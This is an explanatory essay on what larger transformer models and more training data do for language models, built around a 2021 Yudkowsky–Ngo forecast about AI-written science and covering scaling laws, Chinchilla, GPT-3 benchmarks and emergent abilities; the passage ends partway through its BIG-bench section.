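# What more layers and more training data do and do not give language models

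## The 2021 forecast and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a great deal of writing to predict which word comes next. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI built three such models, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, on nearly the same design. Each was much larger than the one before and could do things its predecessor could not. Researchers have argued ever since about what this growth can achieve. Some expect a fixed design to keep gaining new kinds of ability, including scientific research, as it gets bigger and trains on more text. Others expect it to do more of what it already does, and think new kinds of ability will need new ideas.

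In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the sceptical view as a forecast that could be tested against later models. He made it during a series of typed conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, which the institute published as transcripts. In one of them they discussed whether an AI could do science without thinking the way scientists do. Yudkowsky imagined reading a headline that GPT-4 had started to produce science papers that were "actually correct", and was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen". He then imagined a GPT-5 a few years on, with "the same architecture as GPT-3 but more layers and more training", and his answer was still largely "nope". He was less sure whether people could find any way whatsoever to use such systems to produce the papers within five years, which would be by late 2026.

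Ngo replied with the prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which many people had expected to need deeper thought than chess. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics seemed shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Ngo thought that mathematics would need new techniques too, but a smaller jump than the one from chess programs to Go programs. The two men therefore disagreed little about mathematics, and the AI proofs of 2026 do not by themselves refute a forecast about science.

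### What "shallow" and "deep" mean

Yudkowsky's contrast between deep and shallow systems is about how a system arrives at its answers, not how many layers it has, although models with many layers are usually called "deep". In the first conversation of the series, with Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". A shallow system in this sense has learned a huge number of patterns from its training text and recombines them.

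He suggested testing for it by giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it failed. For instance, a model might have learned to answer 27 × 18 but be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He partly withdrew this example as he typed it, because results from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that the two questions were very close to each other. Ngo suggested another sign. A shallow agent might analyse experimental data well for some hours or days but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, much as GPT-3 lost track of a long text.

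When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject, they tried to make the idea more precise by comparing GPT-3 with a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence. Ngo proposed letting the person study an introductory economics textbook for a month, then asking both of them what inflation is and what happens to a price when supply rises. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, so the person should instead read a thousand online arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. He granted that GPT-3 had an advantage in breadth, but said "the breadth doesn't add up because it lacks the depth". In his view, even a later model that could hold a reasonable position in debate with an economics professor would not show a talent for science if it had picked up its points elsewhere on the internet.

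The forecast is hard to score because acceptance by a journal is weak evidence that a paper is good. Ngo noticed that Yudkowsky's position allowed for AI systems that write well-reviewed papers, since Yudkowsky did not much trust the review system. Yudkowsky agreed that nonsense could pass review, and found a news report about three MIT students who had fooled scientific journals. A test of the forecast therefore has to check whether the papers are correct and, on the stricter reading that the economics example suggests, whether they contain something new.

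For Yudkowsky, depth included throwing away generalizations that had governed one's earlier answers and even questions, inventing new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. A deep thinker can do this across unfamiliar fields, where developers cannot simulate a billion training examples. Ngo suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would do only a very small part of the work of inventing molecular machines, since it could not generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed and added that AlphaFold also lacked the machinery to invent such concepts or use them.

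On this account, science mixes shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and it fails if any of these are missing. This is one reason Yudkowsky ranked it above theorem-proving. Three more came up in the September conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. People have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, and it usually requires experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses.

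When an AI masters a task early, a defender of the distinction can always conclude that the task was shallower than it looked. Yudkowsky saw this problem and called it a "valid sibling" of the old complaint that whatever a computer can do ceases to count as AI. He took GPT-3 as evidence both that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that GPT-3's task needed less depth than he had expected. The distinction is useful in a test only if the marks of depth are fixed beforehand, and his list of them is specific enough to use.

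### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

The forecast passage describes three possible outcomes. Yudkowsky had asked readers not to present anything in these conversations as his main argument, because he was answering one person's questions. The outcomes are therefore best read as possibilities he was considering.

He expected that larger models would not produce correct science. As developers added parameters and training text, the models would write more fluently, but their papers would still contain errors or rearrange what is already known. The best evidence for this outcome would be a series of models that differ only in size and all score near zero on unfamiliar research problems. A failure by one model would be weaker evidence, since a larger one might succeed.

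Alternatively, correct science appears because the system has "shallowly learned stuff that adds up to deep stuff". Yudkowsky thought this explanation was more likely if the science did appear. He accepted that training could reach that point, but thought a system that reached it had probably gone "beyond the point of safe shallowness". One sign of this would be that the model carries its skill into fields where it had little training. He liked to say that nobody can train a system to drive red cars well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. The model should also pose good questions that nobody gave it and need few attempts.

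Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar forecast in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log of the series. He expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to gradually become "less and less shallow" until they produced real plans, and he read Yudkowsky as expecting a sharper change. If Shah is right, no single model will mark the change from shallow to deep, and tests should show partial success spreading from familiar problems to less familiar ones.

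The remaining possibility is that the system stays shallow and succeeds through quantity, having "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute" instead of one deep thought per hour. Yudkowsky could not absolutely rule this out, but he felt that betting on it would have been like trying to name the next big surprise in 2014 and picking self-driving cars over Go. He had been more open to the idea in mathematics. In September he told Ngo that a machine might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by memorizing relatively shallow proof patterns and running a very long search through combinations of them. Evidence for success through quantity would be results that improve steadily with more attempts or a longer search, collapse when the attempts or search are cut back, and cluster in fields where a machine can reject bad attempts with little computation.

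Depth will often be hard to distinguish from quantity. Human scientists also think for months and discard most of their ideas, so a long search is compatible with either explanation. We can tell them apart by checking whether the successful attempt contains a new concept or a lucky combination of known steps, and whether the same system does well where no automatic checker exists.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

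Yudkowsky's condition was a GPT-5 with more layers and more training. Layers are part of the *transformer*, the design that models like GPT-3 use. A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's list a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, and then a small network transforms each list separately.

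Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use the phrase "the cat jumped on the" as an example of text that constrains what follows. As the phrase goes through the layers, the numbers representing its final word come to reflect the cat and the jump. After the last layer, the model converts those numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, giving "table" a fair probability and "of" almost none. To write, the program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

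A model's *depth* is its number of layers. Depth sets how many sequential steps the model can perform before it must produce the next token, and this number is the same for easy and hard questions. The model can perform more steps only by writing out intermediate text and reading it back as input. This text is called *written reasoning*, or chain of thought. In 2021 Yudkowsky named the lack of anything like it as a limit. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could search further ahead when given more computing time, but GPT-3 had no comparable setting.

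*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. At a given width, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number of parameters. Widening each layer also adds parameters, and developers of larger models usually do both. "More layers" in the forecast is best read as shorthand for a bigger model of the same kind, as is the slogan "Stack More Layers" that Yudkowsky used elsewhere in the conversations.

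The parameters begin as random numbers. During *pretraining*, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across many passages, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. The result is a *base model*. The score for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average of these scores is the *loss*, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Developers measure it on text that they kept out of training, since a model could do well on familiar text by memorizing it. Loss figures are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that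 OpenAI, for example, compares its base models on a fixed set of material from its own code.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. A standard rule of thumb puts it at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating the corrections takes about four more operations. If a design uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. Yudkowsky doubted that the GPT design would match a human even with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹³ training samples. If a sample is a token, the rule gives about 1.8 × 10²⁸ operations for a model of that size.

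### Why a better model does not show that size did the work

At least seven things can change between one generation of models and the next, and Yudkowsky's wording covers only some of them.

| What changes | What it involves | Part of "more layers and more training"? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More layers, or wider ones | Yes |
| Data | More text, or better-chosen text | Yes for the amount; doubtful for the choice |
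| Design | Different layers, or a different way of connecting them | No |
| Training method | Better ways to adjust the parameters | Doubtful |
| Reinforcement learning | Scoring the model's own attempts and making the successful ones more likely | Only on a loose reading of "training" |
| Reasoning time | More written reasoning before each answer | No |
| Tools and checkers | Programs that run code, look things up or reject faulty proofs | No |

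It is hard to decide whether reinforcement learning counts as the kind of training the forecast was about. It is a form of training, and developers now spend heavily on it. But Yudkowsky was contrasting GPT-3, which had only pretraining, with DeepMind's more elaborate systems, so the natural reading is that he meant more of what GPT-3 got. The model that OpenAI released as GPT-5 in August 2025 also had reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so it is not the GPT-5 of the forecast. Its successes and failures count for or against the forecast only after we separate the effects of those additions from the effects of more layers and pretraining.

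Sorting out requires a measure of how good a model is. Single tests serve badly, because models soon score near the maximum and the test stops telling them apart. A *capability index* gets round this by combining many tests. The best-known one comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, and draws on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looks for the values that best fit all known results under the formula

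expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21.

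The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index came out, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Anthropic has its own version, which mixes internal tests with public ones, according to the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

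Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the score. Every benchmark also consists of tasks that somebody has already thought of and knows how to grade, so an index can rise a long way without any evidence that a model can find a good question for itself, which Yudkowsky listed as a mark of depth.

The index also doesn't show why scores rise, because it doesn't include model size or compute. But researchers can compare the scores with facts about the models. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. The difference suggests that reasoning training sped up progress, but it isn't a clean measurement because pretraining also kept changing over the same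 period.

A more direct attempt holds the quality of the base model constant. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models underlying 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a line that predicts the index score from that loss and the release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best downloadable models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in the base model. This is a rough estimate because it rests on 19 models and no controlled experiment, and Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading companies' closed models.

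Model size does not account for all of the other half, because better-chosen data and a better design also lower the loss without adding layers or parameters. Ivanov's figure is therefore, if anything, a lower bound on the share of progress that came from something other than a bigger model.

Pretraining still matters. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. That broadly fits Ivanov's result, since the base model's loss was one of the two things that predicted the score. But if reinforcement learning only works well on a strong base model, the gain comes from the combination, and there may be no single answer to how much each part contributed.

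The cleanest evidence would come from models that differ only in size. Companies have little commercial reason to build these at full scale, and they disclose little about the models they do build. Loss is useful partly because it isolates pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but adds that labs rarely share such data.

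### Falling loss and new abilities

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people may be making when they say "scaling works." The *weak* scaling claim is that loss falls along a regular curve, called a power law, as training compute grows. Early studies found that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 15% to 55%, depending on the task. The *strong* claim is that new abilities follow as the loss falls.

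The usual argument connecting prediction to understanding is that a model cannot memorize everything, so to predict unseen text it must compress its training text into general regularities, and the best compression of text about the world is a model of the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality".

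The word "well" is a problem here because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in any text are routine. A model can lower its average by getting better at names, formats and stock phrases. The few tokens in a scientific paper that could be predicted only with a new insight barely affect that average. So the weak claim could keep holding while the strong one failed for science in particular, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected. He did concede that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Yudkowsky thought Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of GPT-3.

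Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the weak claim is testable, since a loss curve either keeps falling as predicted or flattens out, but they don't find it very interesting. The strong claim interests them, but they think it can't be tested. Its advocates, they argue, describe new abilities as arriving suddenly and unpredictably, and no result could disprove a theory that predicts only that something new will appear at some point. They want advocates to predict exactly which abilities will appear.

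The objection is fair against the strong claim as they define it, but much weaker against a forecast that names an ability and a date. The 2021 exchange named both: a design like GPT-3's would write correct science papers by the time of GPT-5, with five years allowed for any other use of shallow systems. Their worry about measurement still applies. Psychologists have some idea which tests track which human abilities, but there is no such body of knowledge for AI. A well-reviewed paper, a high index score and a correct proof may each reflect something other than the ability to do science.

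## GPT-2 to GPT-3: one design made a hundred times larger

In 2020, OpenAI ran something close to the experiment that Yudkowsky described in his forecast more than a year later. GPT-3 used the design of GPT-2, from 2019, but was over a hundred times larger and trained on far more text. OpenAI added no reinforcement learning or tools. Few later pairs of models differ so little in anything but scale.

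| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 96 | 2× |
| Width (numbers held for each token) | 1,600 | 12,288 | 7.7× |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 113× |
| Training text | roughly 9 to 10 billion tokens | 300 billion tokens | about 30× |
| Longest text the model can read at once | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 2× |

The figures come from the papers that introduced the two models, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The token count for GPT-2 is an estimate because the 2019 paper gives only the size of the training text, 40 gigabytes, and OpenAI may have trained the model on it several times.

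Extra layers account for little of the growth in parameters. In this design the parameter count is about 12 × layers × width², so the extra width multiplied it by 59 and the extra layers only by 2.

OpenAI made some small changes to the design, such as limiting attention in alternate layers of GPT-3 to nearby tokens, which saves computation. It changed the training text more. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. GPT-3 got 60% of its text from a filtered archive of the web, and the rest from books, Wikipedia and a larger set of pages linked from Reddit. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effects of the amount and choice of text.

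Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. The eight models differ only in size and in a few training settings that the team adjusted to suit each size.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

In 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead left the parameters unchanged and put some solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new problem. The model could pick up the task only from the prompt. Researchers call this *in-context* or *few-shot* learning.

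Larger models made much better use of the examples. The LAMBADA test measures how often a model correctly predicts the missing last word of a passage. Adding examples lowered the smallest model's score from 43% to 22% but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is partly right to call this a qualitative change that nobody had predicted, and to argue that standard benchmark scores would not have led anyone to expect what GPT-3 could do. GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of the ability, scoring 4% on a set of real questions from search-engine users, where GPT-3 scored 30% with examples. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test whether the ability would grow with size, so they had guessed the direction, but they had no formula for how much it would grow or on which tasks.

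Arithmetic is the clearest test, because the researchers could generate 2,000 fresh problems of each type and count only exact answers as correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models when the prompt included examples. It also covers TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and the first round of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which guessing scores about 33%.

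| Parameters | Layers | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication | TriviaQA | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 32.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 51.6 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 57.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 100 | 80.4 | 29.2 | 71.2 | 36.8 |

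GPT-3 had probably not memorized the sums. The researchers searched its training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. It also often failed to carry a 1, which is a mistake in applying a method. But someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length on paper, while GPT-3 became less accurate as the numbers got longer. It added two-digit numbers perfectly, but got about 80% of three-digit sums right, about 25% of four-digit sums and under 10% of five-digit sums.

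Failing on slightly longer sums looks like Yudkowsky's sign of a shallow system, one that breaks just outside its training examples, but it could also come from how GPT-3 had to answer. Without writing out any working, it had to produce the first digit immediately, using a fixed number of layers, although that digit can depend on a carry from the far end of the sum. Many people would also fail at five digits under those conditions. Branwen also thought that the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens made arithmetic needlessly hard.

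It is also unclear how much GPT-3 learned from the prompt. Brown and colleagues pointed out that the examples might only have helped the model recognize a task it had seen in training, and addition is common on the web. Their artificial tasks are better evidence of learning. In one, the model had to recover a word from a version with random punctuation between the letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so GPT-3 seems to have learned the rule from the prompt, though the rule is simple and every example showed it.

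### What the larger model still could not do

The scores in the last column of the table barely change. Every model smaller than GPT-3 performed at chance on ANLI, and GPT-3 gained only a few points in the first round. It did better in the third and hardest round, closing almost half the gap between guessing and the best specialized system of the time. On another test, in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, while guessing would score 50%. The researchers tried several other phrasings of the task, but none worked well.

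"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that GPT-3's design may explain why it is weak at comparing two sentences. A GPT model reads from left to right, so it cannot take the second sentence into account while it processes the first. A model that reads in both directions might compare sentences better. If that is right, adding more layers of the same kind was an inefficient way to fix the weakness, or could not fix it at all. The evidence is thin, because the ANLI score had only just begun to rise at the largest size that OpenAI tried.

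GPT-3 also could not spell a reversed word forwards. All eight models scored below 1%. Size may be irrelevant here too, because the model receives tokens that often cover most of a word rather than separate letters.

GPT-3's news articles are closer to Yudkowsky's worry about science papers. Brown and colleagues had each model write articles for 25 real headlines, then asked about 80 people per model to tell them from human-written ones. People were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with GPT-3, barely better than chance. Yet GPT-3's articles could contain false statements, since the model had no information about the events behind the headlines. Its longer texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. The articles had become much more convincing, but that did not guarantee they were accurate. This is weak evidence about science, because nobody can report correctly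 on an event they have not heard of.

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction", which means training only to predict text, "is likely to hit limits". One reason they gave was that this training treats every token as equally important. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, goals learned from people, and images. Amodei and Sutskever, two of the people most closely associated with scaling, were coauthors, so they already expected to need more than layers and text.

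### The law that led OpenAI to build so large a model

OpenAI chose GPT-3's size on the strength of measurements by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained a large number of models, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed three simple rules:

- L is proportional to 1/N^0.076 when text is plentiful,
- L is proportional to 1/D^0.095 when the model is large,
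- L is proportional to 1/C^0.050 when the model's size suits the budget.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers), D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. The loss falls slowly because the exponents in these power laws are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

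Each further reduction of the same size also takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. By the third rule, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.7 takes about 8 times the compute. Going from 2.7 to 2.4 takes another 11 times, to 2.1 another 14 times, and to 1.8 another 22 times. These factors multiply, so all four steps together take nearly 30,000 times the original compute. It is fair to say both that scaling works and that it has diminishing returns. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI later found that the loss stayed close to the predicted line over a further hundredfold increase in compute.

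Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a model's shape matters by trading layers for width while keeping the number of parameters roughly fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. By their first rule, a 3% difference in loss is worth about 1.5 times the parameters, so cutting the layers to an eighth did only about as much harm as removing a third of the parameters. Only extreme shapes did much worse.

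Taken literally, "more layers" is poor advice for lowering the loss, because more parameters help wherever they are added. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it may hide a few tasks that need many steps in sequence. Researchers have since varied only the number of layers to look for such tasks.

The most consequential finding by Kaplan and colleagues turned out to be wrong. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, which had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Other companies then built even larger models and still trained them on about 300 billion tokens.

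### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind repeated the measurements with over 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large should get twice as much text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. By this standard, GPT-3 should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens, over twelve times what it got.

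Part of the disagreement came from the training schedule, which makes large adjustments to the parameters early in training and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule and used the loss partway through to estimate how a shorter run would do. This made shorter runs look worse than they were, because a model stopped partway has not yet had the final small adjustments it would get from a schedule meant to end there. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

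Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, a and b to their measurements. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

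DeepMind tested its conclusion by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Here is what the formula gives for it and for GPT-3:

| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
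| Extra loss from limited text, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, L | 2.00 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.022, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.088, for a net reduction of 0.066. The 2.00 is a prediction for a model of GPT-3's size trained on DeepMind's text, not a loss OpenAI measured.

The comparison slightly favors Chinchilla, because it used almost twice as much training compute as GPT-3. The formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for a model with 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens, which would have used the same compute as GPT-3. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens, and the rest from using more compute.

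The formula also shows that GPT-3 had much less to gain from more parameters than from more training data. Infinitely many parameters with the same 300 billion tokens would eliminate the size term and lower the loss by 0.06, while unlimited text at GPT-3's actual size would lower it by 0.25.

DeepMind also compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same amount of training compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training text. Both have 80 layers, but Gopher's are twice as wide. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is one of the best-controlled comparisons at large scale, although DeepMind also changed a few training details.

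### Later revisions

DeepMind's published constants were inaccurate. They implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the advice in the same paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its researchers confirmed, and DeepMind had rounded the exponent b too coarsely.

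Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37, which bring the best ratio of training tokens to parameters back to about 20. Their unrounded values give a predicted loss of about 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still ahead, but by roughly half as much. Making GPT-3 infinitely large would still lower its loss by 0.06, while training it on unlimited text would lower it by 0.13 instead of 0.25. Because the floor, E, is higher, both models were also closer to the best possible loss than DeepMind's constants implied.

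*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found the 20-to-1 ratio nearly optimal for GPT-like models trained on a different public collection of text. Developers nevertheless use far more data per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. This is consistent with the law, which gives the ratio with the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget. A company also pays each time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

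*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) refits the formula alongside several rivals to examine how far it can be trusted outside the range of the original measurements. The main lesson is that reliable extrapolation requires training runs with different ratios of text to model size. If every run uses the same ratio, size and text always grow together, and the data can't be used to separate their effects.

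*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) splits the size term in two, refitting DeepMind's data with separate terms for width and layers. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) derives a law with the same split for a simplified transformer that learns from examples in its prompt. In their model, extra layers help a great deal when the statistical structure of the data changes from one prompt to the next, but not at all when that structure stays fixed and the prompt contains plenty of examples. This qualifies the finding that shape hardly matters, though a simplified model can't show how large the effect is in a real one.

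None of these revisions changes the basic form of the curve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still states that doubling model size or training text lowers the loss by only a few percent.

### Why the formula does not predict abilities

The formula predicts average loss over a test set from the number of parameters and tokens, with no term for any particular task. To predict whether a model can add three-digit numbers, researchers have to measure how well smaller models add and extrapolate from those results, which may follow a differently shaped curve.

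As models in the GPT-3 family grew, their loss fell smoothly, but their scores on individual tasks followed very different patterns. TriviaQA scores rose steadily, three-digit addition scores stayed near zero until they jumped between the two largest models, and ANLI scores hardly changed. Researchers later studied whether jumps like the one in addition are real or come from how answers are scored. In 2020, a forecaster who knew the 13-billion-parameter model's loss and its 8% score on three-digit addition had no good way to predict GPT-3's 80%.

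Models with almost the same predicted loss can also differ greatly in ability. Gopher and GPT-3 both trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher is 60% larger, but its predicted loss, calculated with the published constants, is 1.99, only 0.01 below GPT-3's. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The two companies used different text and slightly different designs, which the formula doesn't include, and these differences probably explain much more of the gap than size does.

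A lower loss does not improve performance on every task. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also did worse on four of 62 tasks in BIG-bench, another large collection, including mathematical induction. These tests are small, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, several of the exceptions involve strict reasoning, where one wrong step makes the answer wrong.

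The same gap appears if we apply the formula to the 3 × 10¹⁴-parameter model that Yudkowsky doubted would match a human. With 10¹³ training tokens, the published constants give a loss of about 1.79 and the corrected ones about 1.86. Nearly all of the remaining loss above the floor would come from too little text. Both figures lie far outside the range anyone has measured, and even if one is right, nobody has a rule for converting it into the chance that such a model could write a correct science paper.

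## BIG-bench: do abilities appear suddenly with scale?

GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition was not unusual. Much of the evidence comes from BIG-bench, a public collection of over 200 tasks contributed by researchers to test the limits of language models. The tasks include arithmetic, logic puzzles, proverbs in several languages and guessing a film from a row of emoji.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph, the score stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then rises well above it, and extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise. Two of the researchers sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They looked at GPT-3 and two families of Google models, LaMDA (up to 137 billion parameters) and PaLM (up to 540 billion).

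| How the score changed as models grew | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose steadily | 58 |
| Stayed near chance, then jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Stayed near chance, then jumped with PaLM | 42 |
| Stayed near chance in every model | 45 |
| Followed another pattern, or had too little data | 40 |

About a third of the tasks showed a jump. On one that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. LaMDA models also scored close to zero until a sharp rise at 68 billion parameters, which took about five times as much training compute.

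Another jump occurred on a test outside BIG-bench, in which models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance, and OpenAI suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause. PaLM also reads from left to right, but it scored clearly above chance when Google enlarged it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, so a larger model could do the task without a change to that design.

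Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, although both were bigger and had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training text and a better way of splitting numbers into digits.

### The objection that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

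| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

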